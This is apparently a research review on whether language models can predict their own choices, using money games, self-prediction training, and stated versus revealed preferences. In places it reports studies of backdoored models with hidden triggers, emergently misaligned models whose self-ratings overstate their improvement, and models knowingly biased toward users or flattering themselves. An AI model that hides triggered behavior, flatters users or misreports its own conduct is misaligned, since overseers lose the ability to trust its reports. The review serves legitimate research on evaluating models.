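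The training failed when the answer was long. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then reading off the property, which may be possible for one word but not for a whole story. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5 percent of the time. The training also did not clearly improve results on tests less similar to the training tasks, such as coordinating with a copy of the same model.

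A dictator game in which a model reads the exact prompt and replies with one number resembles the tasks that models learned, while a six-round trust game, or a page of reasoning followed by a decision about a promise, resembles the tasks they failed.

### Does a model predict best whatever resembles it?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for Binder's result. A model is better at predicting models that are similar to it, and it is most similar to itself. GPT-4o and Llama were built by different companies and trained on different data, so GPT-4o could predict Llama less accurately than Llama predicts itself even if neither model could introspect. A fair test needs two nearly identical models.

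Song and colleagues tested 21 openly available models, including pairs that differed only in the random seed used in training. They measured each model's knowledge of grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigned to a correct sentence and an incorrect one, then asked it which sentence was better. They correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model.

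The correlations were weak, never above 0.25. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of nearly identical models or others in its family. The match was significantly worse, by about 0.03, only for unrelated models, the kind that Binder and colleagues compared. After the researchers accounted for how similar the models were, the models' answers matched their own probabilities slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

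This is a good reason to doubt privileged access, but it doesn't show that self-prediction training fails. The 21 models had no such training, and Song and colleagues concede that larger, closed models might do better. Choosing between two sentences is also quite different from dividing money.

Binder's test of changed behavior does not rule out similarity as an explanation for accurate self-forecasts. After GPT-4o learned from Claude's answers, it was still more similar to its new self than to any other model, so similarity alone would also make its forecasts follow its new behavior.

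*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) weighs both studies and accepts that a model predicts its own behavior better than other models do. It credits this to the model's access to its own learned concepts, but does not accept that the results show explicit awareness of how the model processes a prompt. On this reading, the two sides disagree mainly about what to call the advantage. The paper also describes a test by Laine et al. in which models had to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would follow, and did only slightly better than chance. Money games often present this kind of conflict, for example between splitting evenly and maximizing one's payoff.

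Later experiments point both ways:

- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behavior more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers took the other explanations only from outside the model's family, so similarity could account for the difference.
- Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter an answer. Each model learned to predict itself and the other, and the model trained on the other's behavior did as well as the model itself. Similarity should have favored the self-forecasts here too, so this is fairly strong evidence against privileged access in small models.

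*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, from October 2026, still describes the question as debated.

If the goal is only an accurate forecast, it doesn't matter whether a model's advantage in predicting itself comes from similarity or introspection. But closely related models could help distinguish the two explanations. Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 made similar choices in Cook and colleagues' dictator games. If similarity explains self-prediction, each should forecast the other about as well as itself.

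A model may also lack some of the facts that a forecast needs. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found that models were no better at estimating their own sampling temperature than that of other models. Because temperature can change how often a model gives half, a question about rates should include the temperature.

### Predicting a verdict before reasoning about it

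Many models now reason before they act, so a useful self-forecast would predict the decision a model reaches after reasoning. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested whether models can do this without special training.

They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two options, by combining different moral conflicts (such as loyalty against truth), relationships, settings and complications. They kept the 196 on which three model judges, one of them Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, disagreed strongly. For each dilemma, a model stated the probability that it would take each option, under three instructions:

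- Answer immediately.
- Reason step by step, then answer.
- Without reasoning, predict the probabilities that its "future self" would state after reasoning.

Naphade and colleagues then tested whether the prediction was closer to the reasoned answer than the immediate answer was. They measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.8 after reasoning and 0.5 when it answers immediately, and predicts 0.7. The divergence for the immediate answer is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. For the prediction it is 0.03, so the model predicted much of the effect of its reasoning.

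GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues call the result particularly striking in "certain large models", which suggests that it was weaker in others. Ten models scored between 54 percent (Hermes 4 405B) and 70 percent (Llama 3.3 70B) on the task, but the paper doesn't explain how it calculated the percentages. Across this task and three others combined, such as predicting a particular word of an answer, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). That test doesn't test the dilemmas separately or control for similarity.

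The study supports a narrower claim than its conclusion that models have privileged access to their own policies. It compares one statement with another and never measures a choice, because the reasoned answer is also a stated probability. A model that reports 0.8 for option A might choose it every time if it had to act.

The instruction may also have changed the answer without producing a forecast, since telling a model that it is about to reason carefully might make it consider the dilemma more broadly. Naphade and colleagues found some evidence of this in Qwen3 32B, where the instruction to predict spread the model's attention over more of the text. Imposing that wider attention pattern on the immediate answer reproduced 23.9 percent of the shift between the immediate and predicted answers. A useful control would be to ask the model what a typical AI assistant would conclude after reasoning.

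### Training on a record of conduct

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether training can teach a model how often it behaves in certain ways. They first repeated Binder's training on four models, again with 30,000 examples. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted a property of one answer, and how well their forecasts from a description matched how often they showed each behavior in the safety tests.

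| Model | One answer, before (%) | One answer, after (%) | Rates, before (correlation) | Rates, after (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8 | 73.6 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2 | 70.2 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9 | 64.7 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2 | 71.4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting single answers but hardly any better at predicting rates. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model computes its likely answer whenever it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect the forecast to that answer, whereas no single run computes a rate across many situations. They propose looking inside a model for signs that it represents its own rates.

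They also trained models directly on rates, using yes-or-no questions about 151 kinds of behavior. The target was a model's tendency to say yes, measured as how much more often it endorsed a behavior when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". This tendency varies between models, so a description of a typical assistant would not predict it. Each training example showed a few questions of one kind and gave the number of times in 100 that the model had answered "yes" to such questions.

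The researchers then tested the models on 40 kinds of behavior left out of the training and measured again how they behaved. The table shows the correlation between forecast and actual behavior, and the average change in behavior in percentage points.

| Model | Before training | After, with new conduct | After, with old conduct | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 |
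| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 |

Every model forecast its own choices better after training, but training also changed those choices. Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama's choices changed most and that its forecasts after training partly described its earlier behavior. The published numbers show this pattern for Qwen, whose forecasts matched its old behavior better than its new behavior. They show the reverse for Llama, so two numbers in Llama's row may be swapped.

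The improvement was also narrow. On DiscrimEval, which tests how models treat different groups of applicants, self-forecasts improved for all four models. For three of them, though, training had made the model more typical, so the average of other models also predicted it better. Subtracting that effect left gains ranging from 0.07 for Qwen to 0.29 for Gemma. Forecasts of exam results and sycophancy did not improve consistently, and Llama's correlation on sycophancy fell from 0.00 to −0.24. When models saw the exact items, training made no consistent difference.

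### An invented dictator game

Suppose a model gives away half the money in 60 of 100 runs of a dictator game and nothing in the rest, but forecasts that it will give half every time. A researcher trains it on the correct figure, and it learns to forecast 60%. The training also makes it more generous, so it now gives half in 80 of 100 runs. Its new forecast matches its behavior before training but is 20 percentage points too low for its behavior now.

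The researcher can measure the new behavior, then go back to the original model and train it on those measurements. The table continues the example.

| Training round | Record used for training | Forecast afterwards | Conduct afterwards | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 | 60 | +40 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 86 | −6 |
| 3 | 86 | 86 | 88 | −2 |

The process ends when training on a record produces a model that behaves as the record describes. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. They ran only one round, and the error won't necessarily shrink as it does here. If the second round had produced a model that gave half in 50 runs, its forecast would have been 30 points too high. Each round also requires measuring the model's behavior again, which self-forecasts were supposed to make unnecessary.

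### Reporting a trained-in trait

Models seem to do better at describing a trait they acquired in training. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Betley et al. trained models to make risky decisions and found that the models could describe this tendency when asked. Other models, trained to write insecure code, made statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

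In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' self-reports follow changes in their behavior. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored the harmfulness of the models' replies from 0 to 1 and had the models rate themselves on qualities such as good or evil. Across the 15 model versions, the harmfulness scores and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79.

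The models trained on wrong trivia scored 0.71 for harmfulness and rated themselves 0.62. After retraining, their harmfulness fell to 0.43 and their self-rating to 0.14. The scales differ, and the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten replies to each prompt, so the difference between the two scores does not show the size or direction of the models' bias. Still, the self-ratings improved much more than the conduct did, most clearly in the two smaller models. Someone who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the retraining worked.

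A high correlation is also easier to reach here than in a forecasting test. The versions were either untouched, made harmful or retrained, so self-reports that reflected only which state a model was in would score well, even if the model could not predict how often it would act in a given way. Reporting that state may not require introspection. Song and colleagues suggest that a model trained on unsafe code may call itself unsafe because its original training text already linked the two. A model that has adopted a villainous persona might also call itself evil as part of the role.

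Describing a trait is less precise than forecasting a rate of giving or lying. "I am selfish" is true whether a model keeps 60 or 95 percent of the money, and it doesn't identify the games in which the model keeps more. "I sometimes lie for a bonus" is true whether the model lies in 5 or 90 percent of die rolls.

Trait reports also fail when the behavior depends on a condition. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied versions of Qwen3 14B with hidden behaviors. One answered in French only when the prompt contained a code word, and another added a poisonous ingredient only to fish recipes. Such models do not report these behaviors by default. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a small add-on for each model that kept the model's internal signal for the learned behavior active while the model described itself. The add-ons detected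 all seven hidden behaviors tested, but building them required access to each model's internals and training data. An earlier add-on, trained once for use on many models, missed some of the behaviors and consistently reported wrong ones instead.

A model's choices in money games can depend on the prompt in the same way. It might split the money evenly in most dictator games but keep everything when the prompt mentions profit. If it described itself as fair, that would be accurate for most games but wrong for those whose prompts mention profit.

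## Why do forecast and choice differ, and what narrows the gap?

Prompt wording is one of several things that can change between a forecast and a choice. The forecast question may also be more general than the game, the model may be allowed to reason in only one case, or only one may have consequences. Training may bias forecasts by teaching models to describe themselves favorably. Few experiments on these causes asked a model to forecast its own choice, so most of the evidence compares two kinds of statement or two kinds of choice.

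### General questions and particular cases

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people choose. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models. They asked 23 general questions, such as whether pay should depend on contribution, in ten wordings each. They then gave the models specific cases and compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often it followed that principle. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A difference of 0.37 could mean, for example, that a model endorses a principle 90 percent of the time but follows it in 53 percent of cases.

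For questions about fairness, the differences were 0.203 for GPT-4.1 and 0.248 for Gemini. For questions about reciprocity, the topic closest to the trust game, they were 0.617 and 0.288. But only four questions were about reciprocity, and GPT-4.1's difference ranged from 0.267 on one to 0.900 on another.

Some of these differences aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to steer a car into one person to save five, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the last choice as a deviation, although the general question didn't cover sacrificing two. Another general question was whether "people" value looks over money in a partner. In the matching case, the model had to choose a partner while playing Peter or Kate, so the comparison is between a forecast about people and a role-played choice.

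The gap also depends on which answers a model can choose from. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), not the whistleblowing abstract of the same name, tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. It asked each model which of two values matters more to get a stated ranking, and had it choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set the values against each other to get a revealed ranking. It then correlated the two rankings.

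When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its ranking from the abstract questions had a correlation of about 0.2 with its ranking from the dilemmas. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. If a model has no firm view, its forced answer still counts as much as a firm one, so removing such answers leaves a ranking that better predicts its choices.

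That improvement in rankings rests on about half of the comparisons or fewer, because models gave a neutral answer to between 48 and 100 percent of the abstract questions. A forecaster that can skip the hard cases will look more accurate, so anyone relying on the forecasts needs to know how many it skipped.

When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many did, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. The format even affected whether more capable models were more self-consistent. Across 16 models, capability correlated with how well the rankings matched when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (0.58), but not when both parts forced a choice (−0.20) or both allowed neutrality (−0.04).

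Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking of 16 values into its system prompt before the dilemmas. A few small models then acted more consistently with their rankings, but many models acted less consistently, including all the Claude models. The two Llama models in Mannekote's study followed their own forecasts after reading them, but those forecasts were about a single game. An abstract list of values gives much less guidance on any one decision.

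In a dictator game, the model must choose an amount to give and cannot answer "it depends." Asking it to forecast how often it would make a given choice lets it express uncertainty without having to commit to one answer or skip the question.

### Reasoning before the choice

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that answer at once with models that reason first. The title comes from research in which people who decided quickly cooperated more than those who took their time, though psychologists still dispute what that shows. Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times per model. In their public goods game, the pool doubles and four players split it equally, so a contributor gets back half of each point they put in.

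| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Dictator gift (%) | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma (%) | Cooperation, public goods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 41.0 → 32.1 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

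The average gift across the four pairs falls from 47 to 33 percent, which is close to what people give.

A model that forecasts without reasoning probably bases its forecast on its immediate answer. If Gemini had forecast this way and then reasoned before playing, it might have predicted cooperation in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas and cooperated in 3. This gap would come entirely from the difference in settings, though it would look like a very large idealizing bias. The gap would be smaller in the dictator game, where forecasts would be about 14 points too generous on average.

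Most of these pairs differ in more than reasoning. GPT-4o and o1, for example, are separate models with different training. The Claude pair is the cleanest comparison because only the thinking setting changes, and cooperation barely changed between the two settings. Affonso also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at almost the same rate with reasoning on and off.

Li and Shirado varied how much GPT-4o reasoned. It contributed to the public goods pool in 96 percent of runs when it answered directly and in 33 percent when it worked through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first decision cut cooperation by 58 percent. The content of the steps may explain part of the drop in cooperation, because the final step in one published sequence was to "ensure self-interest". Reasoning that ended by considering the group might have had a different effect.

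Other players' reasoning can also change a model's choices. In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 players, GPT-4o at first cooperated about 95 percent of the time. It cooperated less over ten rounds, and the group's cooperation rate ended below 50 percent. A correct forecast of GPT-4o's first move would have been little help in predicting its tenth.

One remedy is to use the same reasoning setting for the forecast and the choice. For several frontier models, users can't turn reasoning off, so the forecast has to include it. Even with the same setting, the reasoning can differ. In the game a model reasons about payoffs, while in the forecast it may reason about how assistants usually behave. A researcher can reduce this difference by telling the model to work through the game as if it were playing before stating a rate.

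### Hypothetical and realistic stakes

People usually gamble more cautiously when real money is at stake. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, looked for a similar change in nine models. They offered each model a choice between a sure number of tokens (play money) and a 50/50 gamble worth ten tokens on average, and varied the sure amount to find where the model switched from the gamble to the sure thing. A model that maximizes its average payoff switches at about ten tokens, and a cautious one switches at a lower amount.

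The models were then told that the tokens would decide how many extra processors an AI received, how strongly developers would steer its future answers toward helpfulness, or how much money a person got, at $10 per token. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences, and 18 of the 20 reliable changes were toward caution. When the models chose for a person with money at stake, instead of for themselves with tokens that had no stated consequences, Kimi K3 switched 1.42 tokens earlier and Claude Opus 5 switched 1.20 earlier. Claude Sonnet 5's switch point moved by only 0.27 tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't move.

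The researchers also wrote realistic scenarios about matters such as pensions, crops and an AI's own independence. Most models treated these much like the bare gambles, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the thirteen. In one scenario, it chose a guarantee of making 14 decisions in 100 without human review over a gamble averaging 45, explaining that oversight catches errors it might not notice itself. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the same gamble over a guarantee of 34 because the gamble's average was higher.

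How much realistic detail matters depends on the model, and for most model families its effect seems to be shrinking. Adding a scenario or a consequence shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 of 21 conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol's in only one. A forecast based on the bare gamble would work much better for GPT-5.6 Sol than for Opus 5. The size of the stakes still affects the frontier models' choices, though. Sonnet 5's risk premium was about 10 percent when the average payoff was $10 and about 24 percent when it was $10 million.

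Claude Opus 5.5 was hard to test because it often refused to choose. In the scenario about independence, it refused 89 percent of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1 percent when the prompt described the sure option first. A forecast that ignored the order of the options could be wrong about whether the model would choose at all.

A real stake for a person is money to take home, but for a model "real" can mean that the prompt describes consequences, that a program carries out the choice, or that the model believes the situation is genuine and acts accordingly. Mikaelson and colleagues varied what the prompts said, and they take no position on whether the models treated any decision as having actual consequences. A researcher can have a program move the money but can't directly see whether a model believes the transfer is real.

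The difference between hypothetical and real stakes may be easier to remove for models than for people. People who read about a temptation don't feel it, which may be why they misjudge how they will react. A model in a one-round text game learns about the stakes only by reading the prompt, so a forecasting question that quotes the whole prompt gives it the same information. But the model is still being asked to predict instead of choose, and it may treat the quoted game as an exercise.

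### Training for a favorable self-description

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. If those people prefer an assistant that describes itself as honest and generous, training rewards that description, but it rewards honest and generous conduct only in the situations it includes. The model could then describe itself as honest and generous in other situations, such as an unusual money game, without acting that way.

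Several findings fit this hypothesis. Asking models about "you" made their forecasts of harmful behavior more flattering but hardly changed their forecasts on DiscrimEval, where neither direction is flattering. When Vaugrante and colleagues retrained harmful models on correct answers, the models' self-ratings improved more than their behavior did. Abels and colleagues found that every model they tested put a high weight on the environment in standard preference tests and a much lower one in games. The preference tests measured choices rather than self-descriptions, but the pattern is similar because models looked most admirable when they had the least to give up.

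Gu and colleagues offer a related explanation for why Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84 percent of their general questions but took sides in specific cases. They suspect that a shallow form of training taught the model to avoid committing to principles. If they are right, training can change a model's general answers without changing its choices to match, although here it produced neutrality rather than flattery.

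Other evidence doesn't fit the idea that models flatter themselves. The models that read MASK's prompts overestimated how often they would lie. Smaller models denied misconduct on behalf of any named model, including competitors' models, so they may have learned to describe every chatbot favorably. The bias may also come from the human-written text that models learned from before assistant training, since people overestimate their own generosity too.

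Researchers could test whether assistant training makes a model overestimate its giving by comparing versions of the model from before and after that training. If the earlier version overestimated just as much, the training could not be the cause. The comparison is difficult because a model without that training may continue a question instead of answering it, and Han and colleagues left such models out of their behavioral tests.

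If models misjudge their own choices because they describe themselves favorably, their errors should also be larger for behavior that people praise or condemn than for neutral habits, such as offering round numbers. If they misjudged a neutral habit as badly and as consistently as their generosity, a favorable self-description would not explain the error.

If the hypothesis is right, developers could reward accurate forecasts instead of appealing ones. Blandfort and Pawar partly did this by training models on measured rates, but the training also changed the behavior that the models were learning to forecast.

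### Where stated preferences do predict behavior

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, that a model's stated preferences can predict some of its behavior very well. They tested five frontier models from two unnamed developers. They asked each model which it preferred in all 2,556 pairings of 72 entities that could receive donations, and ranked the entities from its answers. The models also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and these rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 with the rankings from the pairings.

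They then measured behavior in separate conversations, so the models couldn't simply match their earlier answers.

| Behavior | Link with stated preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Advising how to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
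| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | More accurate for preferred entities in two models, less accurate in one, no link in two |
| Completing multi-step tasks with tools to win money for an entity | No significant effect in any model |

Even where the reading questions showed an effect, it was tiny. One model answered 88.9 percent of the questions correctly for its least-preferred entities and 89.5 percent for its most-preferred.

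The preferences predicted behavior best when the task closely resembled the question. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" invite nearly the same answer, especially since the researchers kept reasoning to a minimum. The donation prompt also told the model that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged it to use its own preferences. In the other tasks the model had a job to do, and Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful outweighs a mild preference for one charity. Alternatively, the preferences may be learned associations strong enough to rank names but too weak to change how hard a model works.

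The finding about multi-step tasks is less certain than the one about advice because it rests on only ten entities per model, and Slama and colleagues say the test could have missed small effects. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that earned a donation did depend on who would receive it.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) shows a similar split. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with 94.4 percent accuracy, but these preferences failed to act as incentives in the behavioral experiments.

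For money games, this suggests that a model's stated preferences may predict which recipients it will favor more accurately than how much it will give. A researcher could have a model rank ten recipients, forecast its gift to each, and then play a dictator game with each. The ranking might closely match the order of the gifts even if every forecast was 20 points too high.

### Running a copy instead of asking

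Researchers can often find out what a model will do by running it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) let models run themselves for the same purpose.

The researchers started with a kind of self-forecast. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 7B made 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with the person's race and gender included or removed. The researchers also showed the models the full version and asked them to decide as they would have without knowing the race and gender. They could then compare these answers with the ones the models gave to the redacted version.

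The table shows the average distance from the answer to the redacted version, measured in logits (the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no"). A distance of 1 means the odds differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the model received | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full version, no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
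| Full version plus a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Asked to decide as if it didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The models came closest to their own choices when they did not try to adjust their answers. Asking them directly what they would have decided gave the worst result, partly because it made them much more likely to say yes. Models may still be able to forecast their choices in a dictator game, because predicting their answer to a prompt they can see is easier than predicting what they would answer without a piece of information. But the result shows that telling a model to simulate itself can change its answer without bringing it any closer to what it would do.

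Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer. When the models received a copy's answer to the redacted version, they mostly adopted it. Their decisions moved closer to the truly blinded ones than under any other method and no longer significantly favored any group.

The models didn't always use the tool well on their own. When asked to decide as if they didn't know something, GPT-4.1 called a copy of itself in 35 percent of cases and Qwen did so in 8 percent. Some calls left in words such as "she", and others left out the question. A model that summarized a dictator game for its copy could also leave out a rule that affects the choice.

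The models also sometimes overruled the copy. In a second experiment, the models judged disputes between the user and someone else, but the copy wasn't told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when it favored the user and 76 percent when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased toward the user. So even a model with an accurate record of its own choice may misreport it, and researchers should read the copy's answers directly.

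Running a copy of the model measures its choice, so an accurate result is not evidence that the model knows itself. The copy also has to face the same conditions as the real choice. If the choice varies between runs, one call is not enough. For a model that gives half in 60 percent of runs, an estimate from 20 copies will typically differ from the true rate by about 11 percentage points, and one from 100 copies by about 5.

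Past choices can also predict new ones. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as drugs, that differed in four qualities, such as safety and efficacy. They fitted a simple formula to each model's choices, giving each quality a weight. On new problems, the formula predicted the model's choice 80 percent of the time. The quality the model named as most important had the most influence in the formula only 61 percent of the time. The formula is only an estimate of what drove the choice, but it didn't depend on the model's explanation.

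Researchers can't always replace forecasts with measurements. They can run a $10 dictator game a thousand times in an afternoon, but they can't safely rehearse every situation in which a deployed model might lie. Games that are quick to run are useful because they let researchers check forecasts that they might otherwise have to accept without testing.

### A procedure for a dictator or honesty game

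The procedure below removes the avoidable differences between forecast and choice, so that any remaining error says more about the model.

1. **Fix the game.** Write the exact prompt, including the order of the options, and choose the system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting. Have a program carry out the choice by moving the money or paying for the reported die roll.
2. **Sample the choice in new conversations.** Run the game at least 100 times with no memory between runs. Count refusals as an outcome.
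3. **Ask for a rate, and show the exact item.** In other new conversations, give the model the full prompt and settings and ask in how many of 100 runs it would give nothing, less than half, half, more than half or everything, or refuse. For a die roll, ask in how many runs it would report a number higher than the one rolled. Repeat the question and average the answers.
4. **Match the reasoning setting.** If the model reasons before it plays, let it reason before it forecasts.
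5. **Ask about AI in general.** Put the same question, with the same prompt, about capable AI assistants instead of "you".
6. **Use several versions of the game.** Include some that change the model's choices, such as playing for itself and advising someone else. Run other models on the same versions to obtain a cross-model baseline.

A researcher can find the cause of a forecasting error by changing one step at a time. Suppose a model forecasts that it will split the money evenly in 95 of 100 runs but does so in 55. If the forecast falls to 60 when the model reasons first, most of the error came from reasoning before the choice but not before the forecast. If the forecast falls only when the model sees the exact prompt, the model was forecasting its choice in a different game. If neither change helps and the model also forecasts 95 for AI assistants in general, it is probably describing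 a typical assistant. If it forecasts 95 for itself but 60 for AI assistants in general, that suggests it is describing itself favorably.
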